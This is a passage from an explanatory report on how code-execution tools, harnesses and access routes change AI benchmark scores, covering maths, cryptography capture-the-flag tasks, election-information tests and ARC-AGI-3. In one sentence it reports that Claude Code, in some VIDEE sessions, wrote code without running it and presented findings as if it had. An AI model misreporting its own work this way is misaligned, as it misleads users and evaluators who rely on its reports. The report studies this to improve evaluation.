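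This comparison breaks the second assumption, since only one of the two models had the extra training. The extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because earlier studies found that similar training in text alone doesn't help when a model gets hundreds of attempts. Still, a fairer test would have used a text-only model with the same amount of training.

The advantage extended beyond problems that are mostly calculation. The model with Python was still about nine points ahead on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to an algorithm. In some solutions, it used short programs to test a guess numerically and then turned to an algebraic proof.

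### GPT-4 on competition mathematics in 2023

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early figures. They are for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that was hard for models at the time.

| System | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 50.4% |
| GPT-4, with the best earlier prompting method | 53.9% |
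| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, told to check its answer with code | 73.5% |
| The same, with a weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3% |

Several things besides code changed between the first and last rows. Telling the model to check its answer added 3.9 points. Solving each problem 16 times and taking a vote, with more weight for answers that had passed the model's own check, added another 10.8. The code effect also depends on the baseline. Code Interpreter was 27.5 points ahead of plain GPT-4, but only 15.8 ahead of GPT-4 with the best prompt.

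GPT-4 and Code Interpreter may not have been the same underlying model. Zhou and colleagues call Code Interpreter "an improved version of GPT-4", and ChatGPT users selected it as a separate model. OpenAI may have trained it further to write and debug programs. If so, some of the 27.5 points would remain with the tool switched off.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using only Code Interpreter and changing the prompt. Accuracy was 6.9 points higher when the prompt allowed one block of code than when it forbade code. It rose further when the model could run any number of programs, since it could then respond to errors or implausible results. These differences are better evidence for the effect of code than the headline gap, though a model trained to rely on code may do unusually badly when told not to use it.

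Checks only helped when the model ran them as code. Code Interpreter scored 69.3% when asked to verify its answers in words, slightly below its score with no check. Checking with code raised accuracy most in number theory, by 8.4 points, and least in geometry, by 0.6 points. A program can quickly test whether a number has a certain property, but many geometry problems depend on a figure.

Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of programs the model ran, but this doesn't show that running more programs raises accuracy. When Lin and Xu trained a model to use code earlier, its average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy stayed the same.

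### Writing a program without running it

Perhaps the benefit comes from writing the program, which forces a model to set out its reasoning precisely, and running it adds little. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MathCoder*. They trained CodeLlama-34B, an open model, to alternate between explanation, code and results. They then tested the same trained model with a Python interpreter executing each program it wrote, and with the model predicting the output itself.

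| Test | Model predicts the output | Python runs the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 69.6% | 81.9% | +12.3 |
| GSM8K | 54.1% | 79.9% | +25.8 |
| MATH | 16.9% | 45.9% | +29.0 |
| SimulEq | 14.2% | 63.6% | +49.4 |
| Mathematics | 20.6% | 74.2% | +53.6 |
| Average | 35.1% | 69.1% | +34.0 |

Running the programs nearly doubled the average score. The gain was smallest on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems that a model can often solve without running code. On SimulEq, which contains systems of equations, the model often wrote a program and then guessed the wrong solution.

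An ordinary model would not gain the same 34 points from code. This model had learned to rely on an interpreter for its calculations, so it was at a disadvantage without one. A model trained to reason in words would probably have scored higher than 35.1%. The experiment does show that writing code is no substitute for running it.

A chat app can answer with a tidy program and a plausible result without having run the program. Anyone testing the app therefore has to look for a record that the code ran.

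### Tasks with large and small gains

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without OpenAI's Code Interpreter on a broader set of tasks, including puzzles, planning and logic. In the condition without Code Interpreter, they prompted the model to reason step by step in text. The results below are for the 37 tasks they set aside for testing, with 100 questions each.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Text only | Code Interpreter | Difference |
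|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymBench | 7 | 43.1% | 63.9% | +20.8 |
| Reasoning-Gym | 23 | 54.6% | 68.4% | +13.8 |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 87.3% | 85.9% | −1.4 |
| All | 37 | 58.6% | 70.9% | +12.3 |

The gain varied across the three groups of tasks, so the average of 12.3 points is a poor guide to any one of them. A short search program can solve many of the SymBench tasks. GPT-4o already did well on the Big-Bench-Hard tasks with text alone, so code had little room to raise its scores there.

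A model also has to know how to use the tool. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, scored 44.1% on the same tasks using only text and 44.4% when Chen and colleagues gave it a code interpreter without further training. After they trained it on when and how to write programs, it reached 64.1%. Someone who tested the model only before this training would have concluded that code execution makes no difference.

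Within mathematics, too, the gain from using tools varies with difficulty. Feng and colleagues list published scores for the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Math-72B and for one that reasons with tools. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both scored about 96%. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, tools raised the score from 85.9% to 88.1%. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, they raised it from 30% to 40%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the last difference is three problems.

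Feng and colleagues' own experiment found larger gains on the AIME. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B to solve problems with code and another to solve them in text, then gave each version every problem 32 times. The code version averaged 67.0% on the 2024 exam, compared with 40.0% for the text version. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 49.3% and 36.7%. The text version had more than twice as many training steps, so too little training doesn't explain its lower scores. The gains include what the code version learned from training with code, so giving a finished model a code tool would not necessarily produce the same gains.

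### An extreme case from cryptography

The largest code-only gain in recent work comes from *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Each task in these competitions hides a short text, the flag, behind flawed encryption. Iordache gave 15 tasks to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1, three times each. In one condition, the models could read the task's files but had to reason in text. In another, they could also run Python with its built-in library.

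The success rate rose from 5.19% to 42.96%, or by 37.78 percentage points. In terms of runs, the models solved 7 of 135 without code and 58 of 135 with it. The percentages for each type of task correspond to these counts:

| Type of task | Tasks | Runs solved in text | Runs solved with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 7 | 0 of 63 | 36 of 63 |
| Lattice problems | 2 | 2 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Home-made cipher | 1 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
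| Classic ciphers | 2 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Stream ciphers and hashes | 3 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on exact arithmetic with very large numbers, and a single wrong digit makes the decrypted text useless. The models often recognised the weakness in a task but couldn't carry out the attack using text alone. Python didn't help with classic ciphers, which replace letters according to a pattern that a model may be able to spot by reading.

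Iordache measured the 37.78-point gain mostly on challenges where code was likely to help, and left out about 90% of the benchmark they came from. But the models had only five minutes per task, and 75 of the 77 failures with Python were timeouts, so the gain might have been larger with more time.

The available software packages can also matter as much as Python itself. On one RSA task, the models succeeded in one of nine runs with the built-in library, and in eight of nine when they could install packages from the internet, because they could then use a ready-made function for finding the next prime number. Being able to install packages didn't raise the average over all the tasks, but the example shows why a difference in sandbox settings, such as the one between Claude's free and Enterprise defaults, could change a result.

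### A better model or a better tool

In August 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 science and maths problems they had written. They connected it to either Code Interpreter or Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions. A year later, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports both sets of results. The table counts only fully correct answers.

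| Problems | Number | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical problems by Davis | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Problems without calculation | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Numerical problems by Aaronson | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

Davis scored o1-preview a little generously. On his own numerical problems, he marked eight answers as wrong but describes errors in ten, so stricter marking would give 22 correct instead of 24. For 12 questions about whether a route between three cities runs clockwise, he tried three, saw that the model had found a reliable formula, and counted all 12 as correct. The problems had also been online for a year, though Davis doubts that this helped much. None of these points comes close to explaining the gap.

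Davis doesn't say which tools o1-preview had, but some of its errors suggest that it worked without any. When asked how many lunar eclipses took place between two dates, it listed dates that it attributed to a NASA web page, but they didn't match NASA's. In a long calculation, it lost a factor of π². A model with web access and Python could have avoided both mistakes, although o1-preview might have had those tools and not used them.

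If o1-preview did work without tools, it beat GPT-4 with a code interpreter even on numerical problems. Many of GPT-4's failures must then have come from setting up the problem wrongly, which a code interpreter can't fix. Several of o1-preview's remaining errors were also setup errors. In one, it treated two positively charged nuclei as if they attracted each other, so doing the calculation in Python would still have given the wrong acceleration.

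The tests don't show how much running code affects either model's score. Measuring that would also require testing GPT-4 without any tool and o1-preview with one. Running code might have raised o1-preview's score further.

Newer models have since raised scores by far more than any tool did in these studies. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and Epoch AI runs all models on it with the same scaffold at maximum reasoning effort. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. Because both models used the same scaffold, a better tool can't account for the difference. Tools may still have contributed, since a stronger model may get more out of the same tool.

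### What "with tools" covers in 2026

Developers now often publish results "with tools", which can mean much more than running code. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, is the most common example. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one setup in which the model had only its own reasoning and another in which it could also search the web, open pages and run code. In the setup with tools, software condensed the model's earlier work whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, so the model could continue for up to 3 million.

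A similar comparison for Claude Fable 5 has to combine two sources. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives the score without tools, taken from Anthropic's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives the score with tools, next to that of OpenAI's own model.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | +4.8 |
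| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 57.2% | Unknown |

Neither difference measures the effect of code execution alone. Many of the questions test specialised knowledge, so web search may account for most of the gain, and the extra room to work may also have helped. To keep models from finding the exam's answers online, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. A second model also read all the transcripts and marked an answer wrong if it had come from such a source.

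The table also shows Mythos Preview 7.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra when both use tools, though the two companies' tools may not be the same. Mythos Preview without tools and GPT-6 Astra with tools differ by only 0.4 points, so a reader who overlooked the labels would think the models were about equal.

OpenAI's table includes no score without tools for Humanity's Last Exam. It lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier but doesn't show whether the model could run code. Readers can use such a table to compare models, but not to work out how much any of them gained from a tool.

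Results that isolate the effect of Python are less common. One comes from GDP.pdf, a set of 100 realistic tasks based on PDF files. Fable 5 scored 29.8% without tools. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports scores of 72.7% and 87.6% for setups that added a harness and Python. The harness alone probably raised the score to 72.7%, and Python added another 14.9 points. If so, most of the improvement came from the harness, and crediting all 57.8 points to code execution would overstate its effect almost fourfold.

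On BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, thezvi gives 38.4% for Mythos 5 and notes that Python helped every model considerably. OpenAI's table lists 67.5% for Fable 5, a closely related model. Python could explain much of that gap, but OpenAI notes in a footnote that its Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, so comparing the two figures doesn't reveal how much the code contributed.

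## When running code adds nothing or does harm

When the whole task is a calculation, running code seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six models write programs for 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and geometry. Python ran each program, and the model also worked out the program's output in text. Only Python's answer was right in 33.08% of cases, and only the model's in 1.61%.

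Those problems all had a single exact answer that an algorithm could produce. Many spreadsheet and document tasks that people give chatbots have no such answer, and on those tasks a code tool can leave the score unchanged or lower it.

### Tasks that require reading

In its June 2026 guide to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI describes a user who uploads a CSV file with ten rows of text and asks for a translation. Because the file is a spreadsheet, ChatGPT opens it in Python and tries to translate it with a Python library. OpenAI says this is less accurate than letting the model translate directly. Ten rows would fit easily in the context window, so the model didn't need code to read them. OpenAI suggests exporting the spreadsheet to a text-based format such as PDF so that ChatGPT doesn't process it with Python.

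The tool that opens the attached CSV makes the translations worse, but a tester who compared the file with the same rows pasted into the chat might blame the attachment itself. A current model may well print the rows and translate them itself.

Programs also do badly when the data contain ordinary sentences. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), all the agents extracted facts from text with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. On a set of patent records, every agent scored 0%. The dates in the records were written in many ways, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the patterns covered them all. A model reading the sentences would have little trouble with either date. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a program that passed text to a language model, and it did so on one dataset.

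Letting a program send pieces of a long text back to a model can make a large difference. The system in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) does this, and the model reads the pieces one at a time. When the researchers removed this feature, the system had to rely on keyword searches.

### Choosing between code and text

A model with a code tool usually decides when to use it. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested that decision on 14 tasks. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates on five of them. In the "code only" condition, the researchers ran the model's program once, and the model could not correct it. In the last column, GPT-4o had OpenAI's Code Interpreter and could choose whether to use it.

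| Task | Text only | Code only | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| Questions about dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57% | 30% | 50% |

GPT-4o averaged 79.9% of the best method's score with text and 80.3% with code across all 14 tasks. From these averages alone, the choice between text and code would seem to make no difference.

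When GPT-4o was free to choose between text and code, it didn't get the better of the two scores on any task in the table. In multiplication, it worked in text when the numbers were small and wrote code when they were very large, and it answered correctly in both cases. It made its mistakes on numbers in between, where it still worked in text. The weaker models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code as soon as the numbers got slightly harder, and they got every multiplication right.

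Telling the model to use code doesn't reliably solve this. One task is to make 24 from four given numbers, such as 1, 4, 6 and 12, where one correct answer is 12 × 6 ÷ (4 − 1). GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible orders and operations. GPT-4o-mini guessed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which equals 25, and used Python only to check it. GPT-4o solved 23% of these puzzles when told to use text and 5% when told to use code, because its programs tended to be text reasoning written as Python.

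The models are from 2024, but researchers were still working on the choice in 2026:

- *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a model's internal activations reliably indicate whether it needs a tool, even when it then makes the wrong choice. The researchers read that signal with a simple classifier and used it to write the opening of the model's response. This gave a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than instructions in the prompt.
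- *Beacon* (2026) changes the training instead, for questions about images. The model answers each question several times. If any answer without code is right, correct answers with code earn a reduced reward. If none is, they earn the full reward.

A code tool may also affect answers that don't involve calculation. In September 2026, Google warned in *Code execution*, its Gemini API documentation for the tool, that enabling it can make other output, such as stories, worse. Google doesn't say how large the effect is or what causes it. A tester who leaves the tool on for a mixed set of questions can't assume it is harmless on the ones that don't need it.

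### Programs that run but give a wrong answer

A program that runs but does the wrong thing produces no error message for the model to act on. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, one agent searched medical records for "MALE", which also matches "FEMALE", and so recorded the wrong sex for some patients. Another extracted part of a book's ISBN instead of its publication year. In 30 failed attempts that the researchers examined on a set of book reviews, the agents had usually selected the right data but made mistakes in planning or writing the calculation.

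The same thing could happen with the 4,000 customer orders if they had a column of comments. A program that counts complaints about late delivery by searching for "late" would count every comment that mentions chocolate, because the word contains "late", and would miss one from a customer who wrote that the cake came a day after the party.

An older study found that GPT-4 often wrote programs that ran but gave wrong answers. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) gave it puzzles in which the last two characters of one word are the first two of the next. The model had to follow this chain through a jumbled list and write down the neighbour of each word it reached. The researchers inspected 20 answers GPT-4 produced with its code interpreter. All the programs ran and had copied the puzzle correctly, but only 10%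 of the answers were right and 65% were wrong. In the remaining 25%, GPT-4 was still rewriting its program when the system stopped it after ten attempts.

GPT-4 never tested its program on the solved example in the prompt, though doing so would have exposed many of the errors. On a variant that also involved counting, it did best without code, by following a detailed written procedure from the researchers, but it still solved only 42%. These results are out of date. Later in 2024, o1-preview reached 70% on the original puzzle when given a description of the method, and a current model would probably write the program without difficulty.

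*VIDEE* (2025) reports six sessions in which Claude Code analyzed a collection of texts in several steps. In three of them, it wrote code, didn't run it, and presented findings as if it had. A tester who scored only the final report would have attributed those findings to code execution.

### Time limits and missing packages

A program that would work elsewhere can fail in the sandbox. As of September 2026, Google's API stopped any program after 30 seconds and let the model rewrite a failed program up to five times. The sandbox had a fixed list of Python packages, and developers could not add others. The list did not include statsmodels, a common statistics package, so a model that relied on it would have to write the method itself or find a substitute. A missing package decided the result on one of the cryptography tasks described earlier.

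Google also limits an uploaded file to the size of the model's context window. A million-token window holds about 170,000 rows of a table like the customer orders, at six tokens a row. The API returns an error for a larger table, although Python could process it easily.

Time limits on code can make text answers look better than they are. Chen and colleagues stopped programs after 30 seconds and counted a timeout as a failure. On one of the box-lifting problems, GPT-4o's program looped endlessly and produced nothing, while its text answer was a guess that was partly right.

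### When the model can already do the task

When a model already scores close to 100% without a tool, adding one can lower the score but has little room to raise it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of the work on recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Giving the models a code environment helped on complex questions about long texts. It made both models worse at the simple task of finding one fact in a long text, where plain models score near 100%. They repeatedly took unnecessary steps, and some answers no longer had the required format.

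A tool also has no effect on tasks where the model doesn't use it. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in software products, models tended not to write code for the easier tasks, and their scores on those tasks were nearly the same with or without the tool. The gains came from the hard tasks where they always used code.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to measure what it costs a model just to work with a tool. They used school maths problems, most of them with irrelevant text added, and a calculator instead of a code interpreter. For GPT-4.1-mini, they introduced the parts of the tool one at a time:

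| Setup | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 90.7% | |
| Tool-calling format, but no tool | 86.8% | −4.0 |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 48.8% | −37.9 |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 |

With the working calculator, GPT-4.1-mini scored 14.1 points lower than with ordinary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 37.9-point drop to the tool-calling procedure, but this probably overstates the procedure's effect, because a calculator that returns nothing useful can mislead a model in ways a working one wouldn't. Another test in the paper is more convincing. When the calculator returned the correct final answer to the problem, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, which is lower than its score with no tool and can't be explained by bad arithmetic.

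The gap was even wider, at 17.8 points, on the problems without irrelevant text, so that text doesn't explain the loss either. Two Qwen models also did worse with the calculator, but when the calculator returned the correct answer, both did better than with ordinary reasoning. The loss may be a different size with code execution, because one Python program can do steps that would take several calculator calls.

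### More correct answers, weaker reasoning

A code tool can also raise a score while making the solutions worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied this in *From Proof to Program*, using 1,679 competition maths problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, running each model with and without its developer's code interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

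One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two of the numbers, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a search and correctly found the sets that start with 1, 2 and 6. For the last set, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. But the search stopped at an upper limit, and Gemini didn't prove that there are no other solutions. It wrote only that the search "strongly suggests" this.

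A proof needs one more step. If the set starts with *n*, the two products on the left add up to at least 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2, and the product on the right is at most *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The left side is larger for every *n* above 6, so searching from 1 to 6 finds every solution. The program was a good way to do that search, but Gemini used it in place of the argument that no larger solutions exist.

To see how common this was, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked only at solutions with a correct final answer and judged the reasoning in three ways. GPT-5 listed the steps in a reference solution and counted how many were missing from the model's. It also compared each model's solutions with and without code and chose the one with less serious errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. A small model trained to recognise faulty steps scored each solution step by step.

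| Model | Correct, no code | Correct, with code | Steps missing, no code | Steps missing, with code | Comparisons won by the version with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 47.3% |
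| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% | 58.6% |

With code, o4-mini's accuracy rose by 19.3 points and Claude Opus 4's by 12.5, while the other five models' accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +4.4. All seven models also left out more of the reference steps, by 0.7 to 5.0 points.

The direct comparisons are less consistent. GPT-5 preferred the version without code for five models, but the version with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two that gained most from the tool. According to the paper's abstract, models without the tool win up to 41.5% more often. That is the relative difference between win rates of 58.6% and 41.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and the absolute difference is 17.2 percentage points.

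These judgements call for caution. GPT-5 selected the problems, judged the solutions and was itself one of the models under test. Counting missing steps penalises a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, and a model with Python may take a different route more often. Without code, the step-scoring model gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. These scores seem unlikely to measure the quality of reasoning across models, and the researchers acknowledge that such scorers have trouble with long solutions.

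The GPT-4.1-mini result is also odd because the model ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If the same share applied to the solutions that GPT-5 compared, and the version without code won every comparison involving code and half of the rest, it would win 58.2% overall, slightly less than its actual 58.6%. A bias against code in GPT-5's judgments is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Having the tool available may have changed the solutions even when the model didn't use it, and part of the gap may be chance.

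For each model, the researchers manually checked only the ten solutions that looked worst on the automatic measures, and found that code had replaced reasoning in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Because these were the most suspicious cases, the figure doesn't show how often this happens in general. The automatic measures were also wrong about nearly half of them. The gap in reasoning grew as models ran more programs, but harder problems probably lead to more programs, so this doesn't show that the extra programs caused the gap to grow.

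The evidence is good enough to conclude that models with code tend to leave out more of the argument, though the average effect is small. A test that scores only final answers can't detect these omissions, since Gemini's search and a full proof would both get full marks for the six integers. The missing argument may not matter to an engineer who needs the number, but it would matter to a student who wants to learn the method or a mathematician who needs to know that the list is complete.

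The choice of metric can determine which setup looks better. With instructions to treat code results only as hints, GPT-4.1 won 52.7% of comparisons against the version without code, up from 45.6%, but its share of correct answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

### Different tools, the same pass rate

Changing a model's tools can also change the cost without changing the score. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, July 2026) compared three sets of tools for coding agents. The first was the agent's default set, with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and for running commands. The second kept the command line and the reading tools but removed the editing tools. The third had a single tool that ran Python and command-line programs.

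The experiments ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 three times per task, on 93 calculations and 100 repairs to existing software. The table compares the single tool with whichever other set of tools was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Calculations | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
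| Software repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Software repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

These agents solved about as many tasks whichever of the three sets of tools they used, and none of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. All three sets could run code, so the study doesn't show that code execution has no effect on coding tasks.

The costs differed because the agents worked differently. On the repairs, Codex combined several lookups in one program and kept the output short, which reduced the text it had to read by about a quarter. Claude Code had to write a Python script for every change to a file and produced 40% more output. Much of Claude Code's extra cost came from tasks it failed. On the 49 repairs it usually completed with every set of tools, using the single tool cost only 4.1% more.

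Yang and colleagues would have missed this pattern if they had combined the two kinds of task, and combining tasks can hide differences in accuracy too. In Chen and colleagues' results, requiring GPT-4o to use code raised its accuracy by 62 percentage points on multiplication and lowered it by 24 on questions about dates. A test with 28 multiplication problems and 72 date questions would show almost no difference between text and code, because the gain (28 × 0.62) and the loss (72 × 0.24) are both about 17 correct answers. With 72 multiplication problems and 28 date questions, code would lead by 38 points. An evaluator therefore has to measure a tool's effect separately for each kind of task, and a buyer can then weight the results by the work they have.

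## The same model in a chat app, through an API and in different test setups

Two testers can give the same model the same questions, files and tools and still get different scores because they access it through different routes. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. Other companies, such as the AI search service Perplexity, also build models into their own products. Each route has its own instructions, memory, safety filters and default settings, and a tester can see or change only some of them.

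### What a tester can set on each route

The Perplexity column below describes the service in October 2025, when Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad used it for their study of engineering exams.

| | Maker's chat app | Maker's API | Perplexity, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name in a menu | Exact name, sometimes a dated snapshot | Name in a menu |
| Standing instructions | Company's own, usually hidden | Tester writes them | Hidden |
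| Memory | May include stored memories | Only what the tester's software sends or keeps | New thread for each question |
| Safety filters | Tester can't remove them | May lack some of the app's safeguards | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort | Levels depend on the plan | Tester sets it in the request | Reasoning option in the menu |
| Web search | App may search | Tester adds it as a tool | Available unless switched off |
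| Temperature, output length | Hidden | Tester can set them for some models | Hidden |

Suppose a chat app gives the model standing instructions to keep answers short and link to official websites. Through the API, without those instructions, the same model might write twice as much and give no links. A test that awards points for sources would give the app a higher score, although the model's factual knowledge is the same in both.

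Stored memories can carry information from one test question to another. If a tester corrects ChatGPT's answer to question 3, the app could save the correction and use it on question 30. Answers can also vary between users, Hsu reports in the New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. The article covers a project by three researchers, who thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

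Safety filters can block an answer or change which model writes it. Techdirt reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its guardrails could move a user to another model if they detected possible misuse. A computer security test of Fable 5 might therefore have scored a mixture of two models, with the weaker one answering the most sensitive questions.

Companies and outside evaluators sometimes remove such filters on purpose. OpenAI runs its published safety evaluations without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour, so the resulting error rates probably overstate how often a ChatGPT user would receive a harmful answer. OpenAI also gave METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Such access helps evaluators find out what a determined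 attacker might achieve, but ordinary subscribers don't have it.

A published score can come from a setting that customers can't select. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI changed a Sol model's score on the security test ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model.

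### Seven chatbots on voting questions

In autumn 2026, how testers accessed the models became part of a public dispute. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, and NPR covered the results. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that 14% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

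Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because companies often build election safeguards into the app. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT has had information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works since October 2026. A developer who sends a voting question to the same GPT model through the API would probably not get this information without adding a similar source.

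The same problem affected an earlier test. In January 2024, about 50 experts rated five models' answers to election questions and judged half the answers inaccurate. The organisers had used APIs, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted that none of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, although OpenAI had promised to direct users there. If OpenAI had put the referral only in ChatGPT, the test could not have detected it. Anthropic's safeguard that year was a pop-up in the Claude chatbot that sent users to the voting site TurboVote, and the company began trialling the pop-up after the experts' test had ended.

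The nonprofit's reply is still a serious answer to Anthropic, because if Claude makes about as many mistakes on the web, missing safeguards can't explain much of its error rate. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the nonprofit repeated. If it repeated only 30, for example, and Claude got a third of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 50%. A safeguard that reduced errors from 33% to 22% could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

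The two statements can both be true, because some safeguards may have been inactive without making much difference. Asking every question on both routes on the same day would settle the matter better than either statement.

In the United States, about 0.51% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app, are specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The web result is the relevant one for those users. But a company that builds a voter-information service on Claude would use the developer interface and, if Anthropic is right about the safeguards, would have to supply its own safeguards.

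### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model remembers

The test setup can matter even more when a task takes many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The model gets no instructions about the rules or the goal. At each step, it receives a grid of coloured cells, chooses an action and sees the result. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. A score of 100% means it completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

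In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, explains the two setups. In the standard harness, the model decides which notes to write down and carry forward. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter harness, uses two features of OpenAI's API:

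- **Retained reasoning** keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next.
- **Compaction** condenses a conversation that has become too long, so the model can keep using its earlier work.

Suppose a model works out on its fifth turn that pressing a blue square rotates a wall. With retained reasoning, it still has that conclusion on the sixth turn. In the standard harness, unless the model wrote the conclusion in its notes, it must work it out again from the record of moves.

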